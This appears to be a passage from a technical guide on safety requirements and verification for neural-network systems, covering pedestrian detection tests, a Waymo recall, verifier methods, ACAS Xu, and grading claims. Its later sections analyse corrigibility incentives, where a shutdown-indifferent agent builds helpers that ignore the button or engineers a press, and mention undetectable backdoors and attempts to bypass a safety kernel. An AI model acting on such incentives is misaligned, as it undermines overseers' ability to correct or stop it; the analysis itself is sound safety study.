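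Engineers from a company that had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 new images. These are the results for four of the six performance requirements:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
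| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The other two requirements limit position error and processing time. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm, and processing the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds, against a limit of 100 milliseconds.

The last row of the table contradicts Borg and colleagues' conclusion that SMIRK meets all the requirements. The written requirement is that 99 per cent of five-image sequences must be free of repeated misses, which allows 1 per cent to fail, but they apply a limit of 3 per cent in the results. With the cage switched on, SMIRK meets the 3 per cent limit but not the 1 per cent limit.

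The cage is needed for the third row, and it causes most of the misses. With the cage on, the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres rises from 165 to 2,927. The averages do not show which pedestrians are missed. The three simulated people in the new images are a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The cage raises misses of the businesswoman from 74 to 87, but misses of the construction worker from 54 to 2,600.

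All the additional misses are within 50 metres. Each pedestrian went through the same 616 scenarios, so the construction worker should appear in roughly 30,000 of the images within that range. The published counts therefore imply that SMIRK misses him in more than 8 per cent of those images, above the 7 per cent limit that it meets on average. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK also meets the limits for children, whom they consider the most difficult group, but they report no separate check for the worker. The cage probably rejects him because the training images show only a man and a woman in more ordinary clothes and a man in a business suit.

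Poor results on a small group can be even harder to see in an overall figure. Only 1,031 images show a pedestrian partly outside the frame, but these cases matter because someone entering from the side may be stepping into the road. The network finds 84 per cent of these pedestrians, or 78 per cent with the cage. If it had missed them all, its overall recall would have dropped by less than half a percentage point.

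The test also provides less evidence than the number of images would suggest. The pedestrian images come from 1,848 simulated runs, about 110 from each, so neighbouring images are nearly identical. SMIRK is required to recognise people whatever their appearance, but the test contains only three people.

The whole system then drove through 25 scenarios with a pedestrian in its path. It braked in all of them but still hit the pedestrian twice, once at 16 metres per second, having barely slowed. Both count as passes because SMIRK is required only to start braking when a collision is imminent. In Jackson's terms, SMIRK met its specification in these two tests, but the requirement that the car doesn't hit people was not met. In the faster collision, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, so even full braking might not have prevented it. In the other, the pedestrian started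 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 11 metres per second, which can stop in about 8 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s². In 13 further scenarios, the object was a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid, and SMIRK never braked for it. The results were the same when the testers varied the numerical settings of all 38 scenarios by up to 10 per cent.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this evidence and say SMIRK must never be used in a real vehicle. Every simulated pedestrian had the same radar signature, and objects appeared beside the road only when scripted, so the tests provide little evidence about ghost braking for animals or road signs. There is also no estimate of failures per hour. The project is still unusually useful as a demonstration of how to assemble and publish a safety case, and the errors above are visible only because the team released such detailed results.

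### Measuring coverage of operating conditions

The testers selected the 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of starting point, distance, appearance, speed, angle and car speed. They wanted every pair of values to occur together at least once, and the scenarios achieve this. However, the scenarios cover only about 1 per cent of all combinations, and the tests could easily miss a fault that needs three conditions at once.

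Any coverage figure depends on what the testers count. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviews 26 publications, of which 12 measure coverage of requirements, 8 of scenarios such as lane changes, and 6 of situations. Counting requirements can't lead testers to a situation that the requirements omit. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) gives the example of overtaking an extra-wide vehicle. If no requirement mentions this manoeuvre, a test suite can cover every requirement without trying it. Situation coverage is the share of possible situations that the tests have included.

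The difficult part of calculating test coverage is establishing the total number of situations. Shahbeigi and colleagues drew up five grids for a degraded car camera, with 252 rows in total, each describing one situation. One grid covers what happens to a camera in use and combines six factors, including knocks, dirt and scratches. These would give 144 combinations if all were possible, but the researchers note which factors tend to occur together and arrive at 108. A team that has tested 63 of the 252 situations has a coverage of 25 per cent.

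The expert input was only illustrative, and the study doesn't show that testing by these grids finds more faults. The grids also leave out anything that only slows the camera or drops frames, on the grounds that the remaining images are unaffected. This is reasonable for requirements on single images but leaves a gap for requirements on sequences, such as SMIRK's five-image rule or Pai's rule that the network must detect a sign in 6 of 12 images.

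A covered row may contain only one test, which gives almost no information about the row's failure rate. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 per cent in each of the 252 rows would take 299 trials per row without a failure, or about 75,000 altogether. A team will usually have to concentrate its tests on rows where a miss is likely to injure someone.

### When field evidence should reopen a requirement

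Waymo's driverless taxis had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, Government Technology reported. That autumn, people in Texas saw them drive past stopped school buses. On 17 October, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. By then, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

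The long driving record was weak evidence of how the software handled stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which contains Waymo's own account, limits the recall to software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release, so none of the miles driven up to July used those versions. Total mileage is also a poor measure of this behavior because encounters with stopped school buses make up a tiny part of the driving. According to the report, none of the passes led to a collision, so a team that monitored only collisions would have missed the problem.

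A rule for reopening a requirement must therefore be based on the right events. Suppose a requirement allows one illegal pass per 10,000 encounters with stopped buses. At that rate, a fleet would be expected to make two illegal passes in 20,000 encounters. If the cars meet the requirement, six or more would occur less than 2 per cent of the time, so the team could decide to reopen the requirement at six. The published reports don't include the number of stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered, so readers can't calculate a rate from the 19 passes. For a hazard this serious, one pass with an unforeseen cause should be enough to reopen the analysis, whatever the rate.

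*CUBICS* keeps such counts for each situation using subjective logic, a calculus that records uncertainty separately from belief. In its usual form, r successes and s failures give a belief of r/(r + s + 2) and an uncertainty of 2/(r + s + 2). Nine successful encounters with school buses and no failures give an uncertainty of 0.18, while 98 successes and two failures in another situation give 0.02. The team can see where it needs more data because these figures are kept separate instead of being merged into a fleet average.

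A team that reopens a requirement has to find out which part of the argument failed, since the wording may be correct. The NTSB notes that Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped. If a requirement said only that the car must stop, a car could comply by pausing and then driving on, and the wording would need correcting. If the wording was right, the fault lies in the software or in the tests it passed, and the team has to recheck every result that supports the requirement.

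The repair also needs evidence that it works. According to NHTSA, all the affected cars had the new software by 17 November, but this shows only that it was installed. The Austin school district complained that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended" and described a recording of a car passing a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. By the 3/p rule, to show that the new version passes fewer than one bus in 1,000, a team would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation.

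Field evidence can also show that the operating conditions need changing. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* covers the driving system as it was before "operational changes" that Waymo made the same day. A company can take just hours to restrict where its cars drive, but if it retrains a network, it has to repeat all the tests.

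## Proving that a requirement holds

A test covers the inputs that the testers happened to choose. A proof can cover every input in a stated range, including all the ones that nobody has tried. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state the verification problem for neural networks like this:

for every input x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

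Here f is the network, P describes the inputs that matter, and Q describes the acceptable outputs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove this statement or find a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. A proof applies only to a network with these weights, so the team has to repeat it after retraining.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, uses a network with two inputs and three neurons as an example. Each neuron applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0:

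- a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- b = ReLU(x₂)
- c = ReLU(−x₂)
- output y = a + b − c

With these weights, y is always the larger of the two inputs, so a verifier's answer is easy to check. Suppose the requirement is that y must not exceed 1.5 when both inputs are between 0 and 1.

The simplest method is to propagate intervals through the network. Instead of one number, each neuron receives the lowest and highest values that its input could have. The first column of results below covers the whole input range, and the other two each cover half of it:

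| | x₂ from 0 to 1 | x₂ from 0 to 0.5 | x₂ from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | −1 to 0.5 |
| a | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| b | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The method finds only that y is at most 2 over the whole range. This doesn't show that the requirement fails, since no input produces 2. The bound is loose because a reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0, while b reaches 1 only when x₂ is 1, and the intervals don't record that both depend on the same x₂. Splitting the range in half gives a bound of 1.5 in each half, which proves the requirement.

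A better approximation can avoid the split by keeping the connection between a and b that the intervals lost. When x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, a is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Since b equals x₂ here, y is at most (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which can't exceed 1.5.

### Exact and approximate verifiers

Now suppose the requirement is that y must not exceed 1. This requirement also holds, but splitting the range of x₂ into k equal pieces cannot prove it, because the resulting bound is 1 + 1/k, which is above 1 for every k. An exact method instead treats the neuron's two behaviours as separate cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then a is x₁ − x₂ and y is x₁. Otherwise a is 0 and y is x₂. In both cases y is at most 1.

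Exact methods become slow as networks grow because each ReLU neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers rule out most of these without examining them individually, but the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method is always fast.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) describes the two main approaches. Deductive verifiers translate the network and the property into a logical formula and search for an input that satisfies P and violates Q. If no such input exists, the property holds. Verifiers based on abstract interpretation propagate whole sets of inputs through the network, as in the interval example, and calculate a set that contains every possible output and usually some impossible ones.

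Interval propagation is sound, so it never accepts a false property. It isn't complete, meaning it can't settle every question even with enough time, so it sometimes returns "unknown". Many current tools combine the approaches by calculating quick bounds first and splitting the problem only where the bounds are too loose.

### What verifiers can handle now

The main public comparison of these tools is an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe this year's round, in which eleven teams entered 13 tools. It had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances, where an instance is one property with a network and a time limit. The benchmarks differ greatly in size:

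| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advice for avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| cGAN | Generating images of a vehicle ahead | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 |

The time limits average about 100 seconds per instance for CIFAR-100 and 20 minutes for VGGNet16. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty, because the range of inputs matters too. The largest cGAN network has 68 million parameters, but the verifier has to check variations in only five numbers.

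α,β-CROWN took first place. It calculates linear bounds like the one in the small example and splits the problem where necessary. The scores don't show how much of a benchmark each tool solved, because the organisers score tools relative to the best one. A tool that solved two of the 18 VGGNet16 instances would get full marks if no other tool solved more. The table therefore shows which problems researchers attempt, but doesn't establish that they can verify an arbitrary network with 138 million parameters.

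### ACAS Xu and a property that comes too late

The oldest of these benchmarks comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that the original design looks up its advice in tables that take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. A proposed replacement approximates the tables with 45 small neural networks that take up about 3 megabytes.

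Once a second, the system selects a network based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The network receives the distance to the other aircraft (ρ), the angle at which it appears (θ), its relative heading (ψ) and the speeds of both aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

The engineers who designed the system also wrote properties for the networks. Under property 3, if the other aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards this one, the network must not choose "clear of conflict". With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the formula is:

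(1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800) ∧ (−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06) ∧ (ψ ≥ 3.10) ∧ (v_own ≥ 980) ∧ (v_int ≥ 960) ⇒ advice ≠ clear of conflict

In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an exact verifier, and used it to prove this property for all 42 networks to which the property applied. The proof covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in the stated ranges.

Proving property 3 still provides little assurance that the aircraft will miss each other. They approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet apart they take at most about two-thirds of a second to come within 500 feet, which counts as a near mid-air collision. In that time, even a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves an aircraft only about 12 feet sideways. If the two are at the same altitude, it is too late for any of the five pieces of advice to keep them 500 feet apart. Their safety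 depends on advice given many seconds earlier, which property 3 doesn't cover.

A property that applied earlier could also fail to protect the aircraft if it covered only one decision at a time. For example, a network could always advise a turn when another aircraft is ahead, but alternate between strong left and strong right. Each decision would satisfy "advise a turn", but the aircraft would fly almost straight on. In Jackson's terms, the property constrains the specification, while the requirement is about the distance between the two aircraft. Whether satisfying the property meets the requirement depends on how the aircraft move and how the advice changes from second to second.

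### Checking the whole encounter

A closed-loop analysis includes this link by modelling the networks and the aircraft together. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, work backwards from collisions:

1. They divide all the states in which the aircraft are too close into small cells.
2. For each cell and each possible command, they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
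3. They round those earlier states to a grid and run the network on them, to see whether it would really have given that command. If it wouldn't, they discard the state.
4. They repeat this until no earlier states remain or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

If every trail ends before it reaches the starting distance, no encounter can lead to a collision, though this holds only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs to the grid. If a trail does reach that distance, Bak and Tran make the grid finer until they find an encounter that also leads to a collision in the original system, which does no rounding.

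Bak and Tran found such encounters. Their analysis assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice exactly and at once, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. These favourable assumptions strengthen the negative result, because a real system would have to handle these easy encounters as well as harder ones. The result concerns an early prototype of the networks, so it doesn't show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded version safe.

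Favourable assumptions weaken a proof of safety. Bak and Tran check for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching at up to 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks, and the analysis would miss it. Clavière and colleagues use a method that covers every instant, but their example fixes the two speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second and puts both aircraft at the same altitude. A proof for that example wouldn't apply to other speeds or to a climbing aircraft.

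### Pixels and objects

The inputs to ACAS Xu have clear physical meanings, so engineers can write the input condition P as a formula. Nobody can write such a formula for objects in a camera image. Xie and colleagues point out that if one existed for stop signs, engineers could use it to detect them and wouldn't need to train a network.

Verifiers of image networks therefore often check robustness, the property that small changes to the pixels don't change the answer. For a given image x* and a maximum change ε, the formula is:

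for every image x: distance(x, x*) ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x*)

Suppose a verifier proves this for a photograph of a pedestrian, with ε set so that each pixel may become 1 per cent brighter or darker. The proof covers slight camera noise but not the same pedestrian one step further to the left, which changes many pixels by much more than 1 per cent. The formula also compares the network's output only with its own output for the original photograph, so if the network mistakes the pedestrian for a post, a successful proof shows that it makes the same mistake for every image within the 1 per cent limit.

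Each proof also covers only images close to one photograph. Researchers can repeat it for many photographs, but most of the images a car's camera will record fall outside those small regions. Widening P to include every possible array of pixels doesn't solve this, because nearly all such arrays look like noise. Xie and colleagues note that verifiers then tend to return counterexamples that no camera would produce.

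They propose putting a second network into the specification. If g is a network trained to recognise stop signs and f is the one that controls the car, the property becomes:

g(x) = "stop sign" ⇒ f(x) = "decelerate"

A verifier can check this because it involves only the two networks. But if g misses a faded sign, P is false for that image, and the car may drive on without violating the property. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data, and preferably with a different design, so that the two networks are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also suggest that regulators could supply reference networks. This would make proofs easier to compare, but someone would still have to test how often the reference network is wrong about real signs.

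### A premise that is never true

The statement "for every input, P implies Q" is vacuously true if no input satisfies P, whatever Q is. Suppose an engineer, thinking in degrees, enters the relative heading in property 3 as "at least 178", but the network's input is in radians and never exceeds 3.15. No input satisfies the premise, so a verifier would report, correctly and probably very quickly, that the property holds.

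The standard file format makes an impossible premise hard to notice. According to Ladner and colleagues, a VNN-COMP specification describes the counterexamples, and a property counts as proven when nothing matches the description. An impossible premise therefore produces the same result as a safe network. A team can detect the problem by using the verifier to search for any input that satisfies P, whether or not Q holds. The team can also try to prove the opposite conclusion, for example that the network always advises "clear of conflict" in these situations. If the original and opposite conclusions can both be proven, no input satisfies P.

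Unit mistakes are one result of what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap, the difference between the quantities engineers reason about and the numbers a network receives. The gap can also make P too wide. If a switch is encoded as 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", engineers often let the verifier consider the whole range from 0 to 1, because checking the two values separately takes longer. The verifier may then return a counterexample with a value of 0.97, which does not correspond to any switch setting.

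Cordeiro and colleagues also criticised the format because it had no formally defined syntax or semantics and allowed only one network per property. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and supports several networks, so engineers can express properties like the one with f and g directly. All benchmarks in the competition's regular track provided their properties in this version. The grammar prevents some misreadings but not unit errors, such as a value of 178 that was meant in degrees.

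### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. A network adds thousands of numbers, and a graphics processor may add them in a different order from the verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who found inputs at which a network violates a "proven" property once rounding is taken into account, and Zombori and colleagues, who built networks with backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding.

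These violations usually lie very close to the boundary of the property, so a safety margin helps against accidental ones. If the output must stay below 1.5, a team can prove that it stays below 1.49. The margin must be larger than the possible rounding error on the hardware that will run the network, which is another reason to repeat checks after converting a network for an aircraft's computer.

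Rounding also caused problems in the competition. Under earlier rules, counterexamples could violate the stated constraints by a small tolerance. If inputs had to be at most 1, a tool could submit 1.00001, and the organisers could accept both this counterexample and another tool's proof that none existed. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraint by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise tools that reported a proof.

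Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the answer is more than about 94 per cent likely to be correct. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, samples many inputs and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results unsound. Vibecheck, which came second, was written with an AI coding assistant in two months. A high ranking is good evidence that a tool is useful, but weaker evidence that any particular proof is right.

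Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. To make proofs checkable too, some verifiers produce a certificate, which records the steps of the proof so that a much simpler program can check them. The team then has to trust only the simpler program. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, produces such certificates, but its built-in checker also uses rounded arithmetic. Another checker uses exact arithmetic but is slower, according to Cordeiro and colleagues.

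### Right in 98.4 per cent of states, safe in none of the runs

Closed-loop analysis is easier when the environment has a limited number of states. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid with two jobs, each of which means picking up a passenger and dropping them off. Every action outside the gas station uses one of the 10 units of fuel in its tank. The safety requirement is that the taxi completes both jobs and, until then, never has less than 4 units of fuel while carrying a passenger.

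A small neural network chooses the taxi's actions. Gross has a language model write the network's weights instead of training the network in the usual way. The language model may revise the weights using a list of the states in which the network's action isn't optimal. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability that the taxi meets the requirement. If this is too low, the language model receives the result and tries again.

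In one run, the network went through these versions:

| Version | States with an optimal action | Probability of meeting the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 37.9% | 1 |
| After the revision based on the list | 98.4% | 0 |
| After one repair based on model checking | not given | 1 |

The percentage counts every state equally, including states the taxi never reaches. The first version of the network was wrong in most states but right along its own route. The revised version was wrong in only 1.6 per cent of states, at most about 110, but at least one of those was on its route. For example, collecting a passenger with 3 units of fuel left would be enough to violate the requirement every time. A test that picked states at random would have strongly favoured the revised version.

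This was the only one of 24 runs in which the final repair step had to fix a network, so the study shows that such a reversal can happen but not that it is common. The networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the largest environment had 16,496 states, far fewer than a car with a camera has.

Two other results show that a proof covers only the stated property. Gross checked six networks built only to complete two jobs, and all six did so with probability 1. However, two of the six violated the fuel requirement with certainty, and two of the six failed to complete a third job. The original property did not cover anything after the second job.

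The model checker also relies on the environment description it receives. If a real taxi used two units of fuel on a hill, a probability of 1 in the model wouldn't show that the passenger was safe.

### Combining guarantees for components

When a system is too large to verify as a whole, a team can try to prove or test its parts and combine the results. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this with contracts. A contract states what a component guarantees if certain assumptions about its inputs and surroundings hold.

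Their main example is an automatic emergency brake that must keep a minimum distance from the car in front. It uses three contracts:

- The perception system reports the distance to within a stated error.
- The controller commands full braking whenever the reported distance is below a threshold.
- The brakes slow the car by at least a stated amount.

The numbers in the contracts have to be compatible. The car in earlier examples needs about 43 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it must stop 2 metres short of a stationary car and the reported distance may be wrong by 1 metre, the controller has to brake at a reading of 46 metres. With a threshold of 44 metres, each component could fulfil its contract and the car could still stop too close. ScenicProver therefore requires a proof that the component contracts together imply the contract for the whole system, and uses other software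 to check that proof.

The perception system combines radar, a laser sensor and a camera by taking the median of their three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate whatever the camera reads. For example, if the radar reads 20.1 metres, the laser 19.8 and the camera 3, the median is 19.8. Nobody has to verify the camera's network for these conditions.

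Both guarantees applied in 35 per cent of the simulated conditions, so Vin and colleagues could spend all their testing time on the other 65 per cent. After eight hours, they could claim with 99.8 per cent confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59 per cent of cases. Testing without the sensor guarantees supported only 91.55 per cent in the same time, a figure the combined method passed within 15 minutes. In a second example, with a drone, the gain was smaller, from 99.61 to 99.81 per cent.

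The tool combines probabilities by assuming the worst case, in which component failures never coincide. If perception works in at least 97 per cent of cases and the brakes work in at least 99 per cent, then both work in at least 96 per cent. The tool therefore doesn't need to assume that components fail independently, an assumption that caused serious problems for redundant detectors. However, it does assume that the separate pieces of evidence are independent when it calculates the overall confidence.

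With a result of 94.59 per cent, the car could come too close in about one case in 18, far too often for a real car. The failures would be concentrated in bad weather and behind narrow vehicles, because the other conditions count as proven. Vin and colleagues assume the sensor guarantees and the brakes' performance, and they leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. The study shows how to combine evidence about a learned component, but it provides no evidence about a real one, because the camera in the example is a simulated sensor that adds a little random error to the true distance rather than a neural network.

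## Judging a published list: listed features and verified properties

Evidence for a requirement can come from an inspection, a test, a proof or a record of use, and published lists rarely keep these apart. A white paper may describe a tested safeguard and a planned one in the same present tense. Readers can separate them by taking the list one item at a time and asking six questions:

1. Where did the item come from? A hazard analysis, a law and a description of the finished product produce different lists.
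2. Does it state a safety property, or an ability?
3. What would count as a violation?
4. What evidence does the developer offer?
5. For which version of the system?
6. Under which assumptions?

Asking what would violate a listed item often shows early whether it can be verified. If nobody can describe an observation or calculation that would show the item to be false, no test or proof can support it. Good wording makes violations easier to describe, but an item can meet every quality criterion for requirements and still have no evidence behind it.

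The evidence then gets one or more of five grades:

| Grade | What someone has shown | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | Nothing beyond the statement itself | "Pedestrian detection" in a car brochure |
| Implemented | A named version contains a mechanism for it | The safety cage in SMIRK's published code |
| Tested | The system did it in stated trials | SMIRK's recall on simulated images |
| Proved of a model | It follows mathematically from a description of the system | Property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks |
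| Supported in operation | The system did it in real use, over a known exposure | Waymo's mileage, for the releases that drove it |

The grades can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. The proof of property 3 covers every input in its range, which no test could do, but it doesn't show that two aircraft will miss each other. A grade applies only to the exact claim that the evidence supports. SMIRK's claim to recognise the three simulated people in the test is graded as tested, but the broader claim that it recognises people whatever their appearance is still asserted.

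### ARYA's seven requirements

*ARYA* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a system built around a world model, an internal representation that a machine uses to predict the consequences of its actions. The system consists of many small "nano models", some of them physics equations and some neural networks, which a central program coordinates. Dobrin and Chmiel are the chief executive and chief technology officer of ARYA Labs, which makes the system.

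They compile seven requirements for a world model from academic papers and from what they call the practical requirements of deployed systems. They then argue that ARYA meets all seven, mostly by describing a mechanism for each:

| Requirement | What Dobrin and Chmiel offer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| State representation | A graph of each domain's parts and relations | Asserted |
| Dynamics prediction | Physics solvers, with accuracy figures for some domains | Tested in part |
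| Causality and physics awareness | Fixed physical constraints, simulation and two benchmark scores | Tested in part |
| Temporal consistency | A store that records every output and its inputs | Asserted |
| Generalisation | Equations reused across industries, and a trial on five proteins | Tested in part |
| Learnability and updateability | A cycle that proposes, checks and applies changes, with training times | Tested in part |
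| Use for planning and control | Three levels of planner and two benchmark scores | Tested in part |

All the tests are the company's own, and the paper gives no version number for the system.

None of the seven features is a safety property. "Predict how the state changes over time given actions" describes an ability but sets no limit on how wrong a prediction may be. Temporal consistency comes closest. It would be a safety property if it were defined as "the system never issues two contradictory predictions for the same moment", but the definition requires only "coherent evolution in time".

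A system could meet the whole list and still be dangerous. Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. In their example, a robot loses track of an obstacle that is briefly hidden. Its model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. The one bad prediction would barely change an average accuracy score. Accurate predictions would also help a planner pursue a harmful goal.

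The benchmark scores are evidence of ability, though weaker than they look. ARYA reached 99.89 per cent on CLadder, a test of causal reasoning. According to Dobrin and Chmiel, all the benchmark results come from solvers with no neural network parameters, but some of the models they describe in use are neural networks, so the tested configuration differs from the deployed one. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, ARYA scored 80.5 per cent by "treating canonical solutions as immutable 'physics laws'". Canonical solutions in such benchmarks are normally the reference answers, and if the phrase means that here, the system had the answers in advance. To their credit, Dobrin and Chmiel also report a score of zero on a test of software engineering and name the benchmarks on which other systems lead.

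### A kernel that nothing can bypass

In a separate claim about safety, the white paper describes a program called the Safety Kernel that runs as its own service. Every operation that changes the system's state needs a cryptographically signed authorisation from the kernel. Dobrin and Chmiel call it "unfireable" because no component, including the one that modifies ARYA's own code, can disable or bypass it.

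This is a proper safety property because a single state-changing operation without a valid authorisation would violate it, and the violation could appear in a log. There are three kinds of evidence.

Dobrin and Chmiel first cite a perfect score on the AI Safety Index as validation of the kernel's "architectural integrity". They refer to the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 index, in which experts grade companies on their safety practices. The white paper instead compares systems, listing the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 25 per cent, and doesn't explain how scores for systems were derived from an index of companies. Even a good score for general safety wouldn't show that a particular program can't be bypassed.

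The second piece of evidence is stronger. The kernel blocked all 40 attempts to bypass it. If these were a random sample of the attacks it will face, the formula for clean test records would support an attack success rate below about 7 per cent. But attackers don't choose at random, and the paper doesn't describe who made the attempts or what they tried.

Dobrin and Chmiel also report formal checks with Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying or violating a logical formula. The median check took 2.11 milliseconds, against a design target of 100 to 500. They don't print the formulas, so readers can't tell what the checks proved. The speed could reflect good engineering or very simple properties.

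On this evidence, the claim "blocked 40 attempts" is tested, but "cannot be bypassed" is only asserted. The company could raise the second claim's grade by publishing the formulas, the model they apply to and the software version. It would still need an argument about the kernel's decisions, because a kernel that authorised every request would also satisfy the rule that nothing happens without authorisation.

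The claims about operation are harder to grade. Dobrin and Chmiel write in one place that ARYA is in production in three industries and in others that it is in seven. The seven in their abstract include medical devices, but the seven case studies cover pharmaceutical regulation instead. They present work on a NASA telescope as a case from a "high-stakes production environment", then explain that it was a demonstration for NASA using public data. They give no operating hours or incident counts. The white paper doesn't support a claim about the safety of these systems in operation, though some may well be in daily use.

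### The corrigibility desiderata

A list becomes easier to judge when its writers turn it into mathematics, even if the result is bad news. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues did this in *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper about AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. They considered an agent with a shutdown button and asked for a utility function, the formula that scores outcomes for the agent, with five features:

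- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- Any helpers or successors it builds also obey the button.
- Otherwise it pursues its normal task.

One approach, which builds on earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, makes the agent indifferent to the button. Let N be its score for the normal task and S its score for shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives N. If somebody does, it receives S plus a correction:

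E[N | not pressed] − E[S | pressed]

where E stands for the expected value. If the probability of a press is q, the agent's expected score is

(1 − q) · E[N | not pressed] + q · (E[S | pressed] + E[N | not pressed] − E[S | pressed])

The two terms with S cancel, leaving E[N | not pressed]. Since q no longer appears, changing the probability of a press does not by itself benefit the agent.

The same result shows that the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a helper that obeys the button earns 9 points on the normal task, and one that ignores it earns 10. The agent builds the one that ignores the button, so the fourth item fails.

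The third item can fail too. Suppose a project will earn 10 points or 0 with equal probability, so the agent expects 5. If the agent can arrange for someone to press the button whenever the project is about to fail, every case without a press is a success. The expected score then rises to 10, which gives the agent a reason to get the button pressed.

Soares and colleagues examined faults of this kind, along with a variant of the formula that avoids the second one. They concluded that nobody had yet shown any proposal to satisfy the whole list. Their paper doesn't provide a working safeguard, but readers can check which items fail and why, which they can't do with ARYA's list. The desiderata are still partly informal. An incentive is a fact about how the agent would choose in many situations, so a single run can refute "never disables the button" but not "no incentive to prevent the press".

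### Proof-Carrying Contracts

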